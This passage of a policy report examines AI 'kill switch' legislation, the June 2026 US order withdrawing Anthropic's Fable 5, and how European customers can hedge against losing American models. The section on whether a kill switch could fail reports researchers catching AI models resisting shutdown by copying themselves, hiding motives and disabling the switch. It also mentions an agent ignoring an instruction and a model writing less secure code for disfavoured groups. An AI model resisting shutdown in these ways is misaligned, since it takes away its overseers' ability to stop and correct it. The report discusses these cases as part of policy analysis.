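| June 2026 letter | Commerce Secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; no published threshold | None published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the intelligence director | A covered incident has occurred; the response must be proportionate | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court; a petition doesn't pause the order |
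| Amodei's proposals | Government, using outside assessments | Unacceptable risk or failure to meet safety standards | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

The bill probably wouldn't have justified the June shutdown. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and there is no public evidence that it caused deaths or major damage. But the bill wouldn't repeal the export control powers that Lutnick used, so a future Commerce Secretary who found the bill's standards inconvenient could still send a letter like his.

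Its definition of a lost-control incident is also broad. If the freight company's agent ignored an instruction and rerouted a shipment of medicine, an official could argue that it had pursued an unintended goal in a high-stakes setting. The proportionality requirement would then have to prevent a complete shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggest a useful way to apply that requirement, in which officials identify the source of the incident, find the least disruptive action that would stop it, contact whoever can take that action, and check that it worked. For the freight company, blocking one agent's credentials would probably be enough.

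The developer could appeal fairly quickly. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. Under these deadlines, Anthropic would have had an answer within a week in June. The developer could also petition the appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

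Customers would get less protection. The developer would have to tell them about the order where practicable, but they couldn't use the bill's appeal procedure. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would still have needed another legal basis for its case. But officials writing the rules under the bill would have to consider measures such as moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If the freight company's provider offered an older monitor, that could matter more than a right to appeal.

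A developer could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Judging by its share prospectus, Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $120 million a day. A fine of a sixth of its revenue might not be enough to make the company switch off its main product, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

### Amodei's plan to act before release

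Amodei's proposals would reduce the need for emergency shutdowns by catching problems earlier. Days before the June order, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that they should have to pass technical tests, with their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed. An accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but it also warns against overly broad powers.

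In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. It rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Evaluators inside a company could give officials much better evidence than a phone call about a jailbreak does. But they also need legal protection, because an order like the one in June would cut a Canadian evaluator off from the model she was supposed to assess.

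According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. Under such a law, California could write its own shutdown rules. The state might then order a provider to shut down a model that the federal government wants to keep online.

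In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses this by proposing binding law and outside evaluators. But rules that suit the largest developer could still put its competitors at a disadvantage, so Congress shouldn't let Anthropic write the details.

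### Could a kill switch fail, or cause the disaster itself?

Semafor reports that researchers have caught AI models trying to resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. This is a good reason not to rely on one switch, but switches are still useful because a model can resist only if it has the access and ability to do so. A chatbot that only answers questions about leases, for example, can't stop its provider from rejecting the next request.

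The House bill would do less about the Brown University scenario. The mid-sized firm running the dangerous agent probably wouldn't earn enough to meet the bill's $500 million threshold. The bill would cover the developer, but the developer couldn't switch the agent off. Colgan and colleagues similarly object that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also acknowledges that the bill wouldn't apply to open-weight models.

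ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that leaving switches to companies is too slow, because a developer that notices a dangerous fault in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, therefore wants governments to have their own switches. On 12 June, about nine hours passed between the government's first call to Anthropic and the shutdown, which would be far too long if an agent were breaking into hospital computer systems. But nearly half of that time passed before the formal letter arrived. A law that settled in advance who could give the order might shorten that wait without giving officials direct control.

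If the government controlled a kill switch directly, a hacker, a foreign agent or an AI system that broke into it could disable several companies' models at once. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that even the House bill would bring about disaster. That seems too strong, since hosted providers can already switch off their models and would still carry out the order themselves under the bill. But the risk will grow as power companies and hospitals come to depend on AI, and the bill rightly directs officials to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

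Lawmakers have public support for acting on AI risk. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Klaassen and Frazier warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Britain's government rejected calls for such a switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). A British switch would have limited effect on models that run on American servers.

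If Congress doesn't pass the House bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh 2026, *AI*). That could improve the bill's chances, but President Trump could still veto it.

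## Who depends on revocable AI, and how can they protect themselves?

Most companies and governments that use frontier models buy them from a few American providers. Many could manage without the very best model for a while, because older and cheaper ones do most of their work. Losing every American model at once would be much harder to cope with, and the cheapest protections don't cover that. European governments have announced large sums for AI since June 2026, but they had planned some of this spending before the order and haven't yet found all the money. There is little evidence that customers left American providers because of the order.

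### A translation company and a health service

If the Lisbon translation company loses its model, it can pay freelancers, deliver late or turn work away. A public service has fewer choices. Suppose a regional health service uses a hosted model to sort 20,000 referral letters a day by urgency, a job that takes a clerk four minutes a letter. Doing it by hand would take about 1,330 hours a day, or the full-time work of 167 people. If those clerks moved to other jobs a year ago, the health service can't get them back within days. It can't turn patients away either, and procurement rules may keep it from signing with another vendor for months.

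The health service may not know that it depends on the model, because it might have bought a records program from a company like the Berlin software firm. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that, after the June order, the British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the withdrawn model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so those pilots can't have got far. A cut-off after two years of use would stop much more hospital work.

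### How concentrated is the supply?

*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, put Anthropic's share of the business market at 43.5% in July 2026 and OpenAI's at 39.7%. A business may pay both companies, so the figures can't simply be added. But they suggest that most businesses that pay for AI would be affected if both companies stopped serving customers on the same day.

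Europe has few alternatives of its own if it loses access to foreign AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official figures showing that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. The French company Mistral is Europe's most credible AI developer, but its models lag behind the American ones. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. Europe would therefore struggle to run replacements for everyone even if it had good enough model weights.

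Losing the best model is a much smaller problem than losing every model. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the word fragments providers count to measure use) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending with the company. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Another shutdown like the one in June would not affect most of this use, as long as the older models kept running.

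Security teams are the main exception. A bank that searches its own software for flaws has to find them before attackers do, so last year's model may no longer be good enough.

### Did Washington aim a kill switch at Europe?

Before June, Europeans who feared an American kill switch could cite the International Criminal Court as an example, but its prosecutor was under sanctions. The June order affected ordinary customers accused of nothing, and Washington neither exempted nor warned its allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis reports that the French MP Philippe Latombe thought the order refuted those who had said the United States would never order a general disruption of digital services in Europe. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left also treated the order as a threat to French independence. Former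 prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, an essential service that somebody else could switch off.

This argument holds even if the United States is not hostile to Europe. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that Washington has shown it can act alone to use AI access as a foreign policy tool, with immediate worldwide effect. Europeans also had reasons to doubt its restraint, since President Trump had imposed unexpected tariffs on allies and demanded Greenland from Denmark. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. A hospital manager in Helsinki could reasonably worry that she might lose access to a model in the next trade dispute.

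Christakis accepts that Europe is dependent but denies that officials were targeting it. He points out that they first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, and he thinks the order mentioned foreigners only because officials had no other legal tool that would work as quickly. Emergency sanctions powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies supply products than to making them withdraw them. No agency can recall AI software the way regulators can act against a dangerous medicine.

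AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* also finds it plausible that Washington wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone. Nick Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026) adds that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without hurting some of the most profitable US companies.

Christakis is probably right about the motive, since Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the models offline was the goal. But his essay doesn't deal with the letter of 26 June, which let American organisations use Mythos 5 again while partners abroad waited. Officials may have found the Americans easier to vet, but for those few days the controls favoured Americans over allies. Christakis also concedes that nationality is a poor test of danger, since the order barred a French expert who defends a power grid but not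 an American criminal.

The motive for cut-offs should affect what customers prepare for. If officials cut off access mainly because of security scares, future cut-offs will probably be short and affect the newest models, so an older model from the same vendor may be an adequate backup. If the US government starts using access to win disputes, it could withdraw every American model for months, and customers would need a supplier it can't give orders to.

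### What have Europe and others done since?

Some of Europe's plans are older than the order. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that France, Germany and the European Commission were already working on a European frontier laboratory in November 2025. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order, the Commission published a "technological sovereignty" package covering chips, cloud computing and AI. The Commission hopes for €422 billion of investment over ten years but hasn't confirmed where the money will come from. The package's two main laws could take 18 to 24 months to negotiate, DigiconAsia reports, so they may not pass until 2028.

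Governments also went ahead with smaller programmes, at least two of which were under way before the order. In July the German innovation agency SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams for a €125 million contest to build frontier laboratories. Each team can win up to €26.5 million, so at most four could receive the full amount. The EU also invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It had announced the plan in February 2025. In September, 19 EU countries launched a project to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026).

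The sums grew again in November, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed €500 billion from private investors and the next EU budget for computing power and its own top models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). On 25 November the Commission proposed a €50 billion fund to buy stakes in European AI and quantum computing companies. The fund would be ten times the size of the EU's existing Scaleup Europe Fund, based on figures in Stanciuc's *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (2026).

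On 2 December seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will create a research laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years and that governments will contribute computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

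The private money comes to €160 million a year, which is about what Anthropic earned every day and a half in 2026. A non-profit laboratory doesn't have to serve millions of customers, so it can do useful research on much less. But it probably couldn't train and run a replacement for the leading American models on that budget. An EU envoy said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). EFAI may not open until several months into that period.

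European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to catch up with American AI. The Decoder reports that some want huge joint investment, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances. She doubts that catching up is worth the cost if the best American models are only a few percentage points better. Her argument makes sense for sorting referral letters, but less so for finding software flaws before an attacker does.

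Two days after the order, the Indian industry leader Shweta Rajpal Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that countries need models trained, hosted and governed at home. India's government had already started on this in March 2024, when it approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission. South Korea has a state-backed contest to build Korean-language models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan, by contrast, suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. That would protect Japan from another order against Anthropic alone, but not from one against American models in general.

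### What has Washington promised?

The United States has promised its allies very little. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, and later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after informal guarantees that members wouldn't have to copy US chip controls, such as those on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's top digital official, went to Washington to sign. His first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he didn't get even an informal promise.

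Europe has sometimes gained access to a frontier model without a guarantee that it would keep that model or get the next one. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had received a model it had been waiting for since the summer.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that acting alone may give the United States more leverage in the short term but could push allies to depend on it less. American officials understand this risk. In 2025 they relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips because they feared Chinese buyers would switch to Huawei.

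### Which protections work against which cut-offs?

| Protection | What it covers | What it doesn't cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American vendor | One vendor's ban, failure or withdrawal | An order to all American vendors | A second contract and some programming |
| Tested fallback model | Sudden loss of the usual model | Loss of the fallback too | Staff time for repeated tests |
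| Open-weight model on owned hardware | Any decision by a provider | New chips and newer models | Servers and specialist staff |
| Locally owned cloud | Withdrawal by a foreign cloud company | Withdrawal of a foreign hosted model | Higher prices or fewer services |
| Contract terms | Cut-offs the vendor chooses | Government orders | Bargaining power |
| Treaty or standing licence | Some government orders | Emergencies and vendors' own decisions | Political concessions |

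Suppose each American vendor has a 5% chance every year of a long cut-off, with 3 percentage points coming from its own troubles and 2 from orders that affect all American vendors. Adding a second vendor reduces a customer's risk from 5% to about a 2.1% chance of losing access to both. That is the 2% they share plus a 0.09% chance (3% × 3%) that both have separate troubles in the same year. A third American vendor would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk is shared.

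In June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that the US government had approved, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). For a few days, most customers could use neither company's newest model. Customers of both companies could still choose from many older models, though not the most capable ones.

### How much testing is worthwhile?

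Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that companies should plan for models becoming unavailable. The simplest plan is to choose a fallback and test it on real work. Testing takes time, though, and a small company can overdo it.

The Lisbon company's usual model makes mistakes in 3% of its 100,000 sentences a month, and an untested fallback might make them in 9%. Suppose the company could find a fallback with a 5% error rate by testing several models. At two minutes a correction, the better fallback would save about 133 hours in a month, or 80 hours during an 18-day cut-off like the one in June. Checking 2,000 test sentences at two minutes each takes 67 hours. If the company expects one such cut-off a year, one test a year would therefore save slightly more time than it takes, but four tests would take 267 hours, more than they would save.

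The health service should test more often, because a wrongly sorted letter could delay a cancer diagnosis. It could also keep a few clerks who still know how to sort letters and have them check a sample every day. They would have to be paid all year, but they could deal with the most urgent letters on the first morning of a cut-off and would find errors in the meantime.

### How good are open-weight models?

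Open-weight models improved quickly in 2026. In June, DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as the Anthropic and OpenAI models of February and March, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came within one percentage point of Opus 4.8 on a test of long, practical tasks at about a fifth of the cost, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks a month later.

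Specialised versions can do better still. In August the legal software company Harvey announced a model built on Kimi K3 that beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. American developers have since released stronger hosted models, including GPT-6 Astra in September. The best open-weight models remain some months behind, but they are good substitutes for most office work.

Running one on owned hardware makes sense only for a large user. Suppose a suitable server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, which is about $8,300 a month before electricity and staff. The Lisbon company's sentences come to about 4 million tokens of output a month. That costs $200 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, and about $14 at the $3.48 DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro. Input and hidden reasoning would add to the bill, but even $2,000 would be less than a quarter of the server's monthly cost. A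 national health service could keep the same server busy all day and might save money.

A smaller customer can rent an open-weight model instead, but it should check who owns the servers. Nolan reports that Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi K3 through their clouds. A European who used the Chinese model this way would still need an American company's permission. But a customer that keeps a copy of the weights can move to another host, which it could never do with Fable 5.

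The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which creates other risks. Beijing can't switch off a downloaded copy, but the copy may refuse certain topics or write less secure code for disfavoured groups, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1. Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models in July, according to Fortune (2026). If it imposed them, a European company with an office in New York might have to stop using a model that still worked.

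### Did customers switch after June?

Ramp found that in July 2026, 6.1% of businesses with AI spending paid for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Most of that period came before the order, and the platforms also carry models that aren't Chinese. In July, weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic gained 1.1 percentage points, more than any other vendor. Ramp's customers are mostly American, so its figures could miss a larger move in Europe.

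In the week of the order, Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Low prices are a better explanation for their popularity than the order, which came late that Friday, after almost all of the week's use.

Thomson Reuters moved some document review in August from Claude to its own model, which it built from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, gave cost and specialisation as the reasons and didn't mention the shutdown. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Intelligence agencies seldom choose such a supplier in a few days, so the French agency had probably decided before the order.

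All this evidence is thin. One common reaction, keeping an American vendor while quietly testing a Chinese model as a backup, would hardly change any of these figures.

### Local clouds, contracts and treaties

A data centre in Frankfurt doesn't protect its customers from the US government if an American company owns it. The European Commission has therefore proposed levels of sovereignty for public cloud contracts. The strictest level would require complete EU ownership and control, cleared staff and independent audits, and would bar any data sent to a model from leaving Europe. But Nolan reports that only about 10% of contracts would have to meet a strong standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". A stricter rule would cover more services, but it could leave hospitals with fewer suppliers and higher bills.

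Austria has urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting would protect Europeans only if a European operator held the model weights, as the Pentagon's contractors hold the weights for their version of Claude. Anthropic would have to trust that operator with its most valuable secret. The US government could also forbid Anthropic to send the next version, and it would have firmer legal grounds than it had in June.

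Contracts help most when the vendor itself decides to withdraw a service. A large customer could ask for six months' notice before the vendor retires a model, help moving to another, and a refund if the service stops. The Lisbon company probably has to accept the standard terms. No contract can oblige an American vendor to disobey a lawful order. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order ended before a judge considered its claim that it had a contractual right to Fable 5.

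Governments could cover that gap with a treaty. The United States might promise to consult allies before a cut-off and to keep hospitals and security teams connected for, say, 90 days. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and officials described the events of June as one. Commerce could also issue a standing licence for such users without a treaty, which would be much quicker, but it could withdraw the licence just as quickly, as OFAC did with some of its Iran licences.

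### Chips and updates

Even a country with its own models and clouds would need chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. A server already in Lisbon will keep working if Washington stops exports. But if the health service retires a quarter of its original servers every year and can't buy more, half will be left after two years. The November rule on rented chips was a reminder to data centres that BIS can attach conditions to later deliveries.

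Europe won't replace these chips soon. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a planned European design centre is intended to produce its first designs by 2028, mainly for robots, cars, aircraft and defence. The centre's funding is not settled, and factories would need more time to make the chips. The Commission wants Europe to make at least 20% of the world's most advanced chips by 2030. In the meantime, ASML gives Europe some influence because American chip companies depend on factories that use its machines, but withholding the machines would hurt Europe's own chip supply too.

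Software needs replacing as well. A downloaded model will keep sorting letters for years, but it won't have information about new medicines unless somebody retrains it or supplies it. The company that published the model may not release the weights of its next version. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site from which many people download open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. A health service that relies on such a model should therefore store its own copy of the weights and the software that runs them, which costs little more than the price of a few disks.
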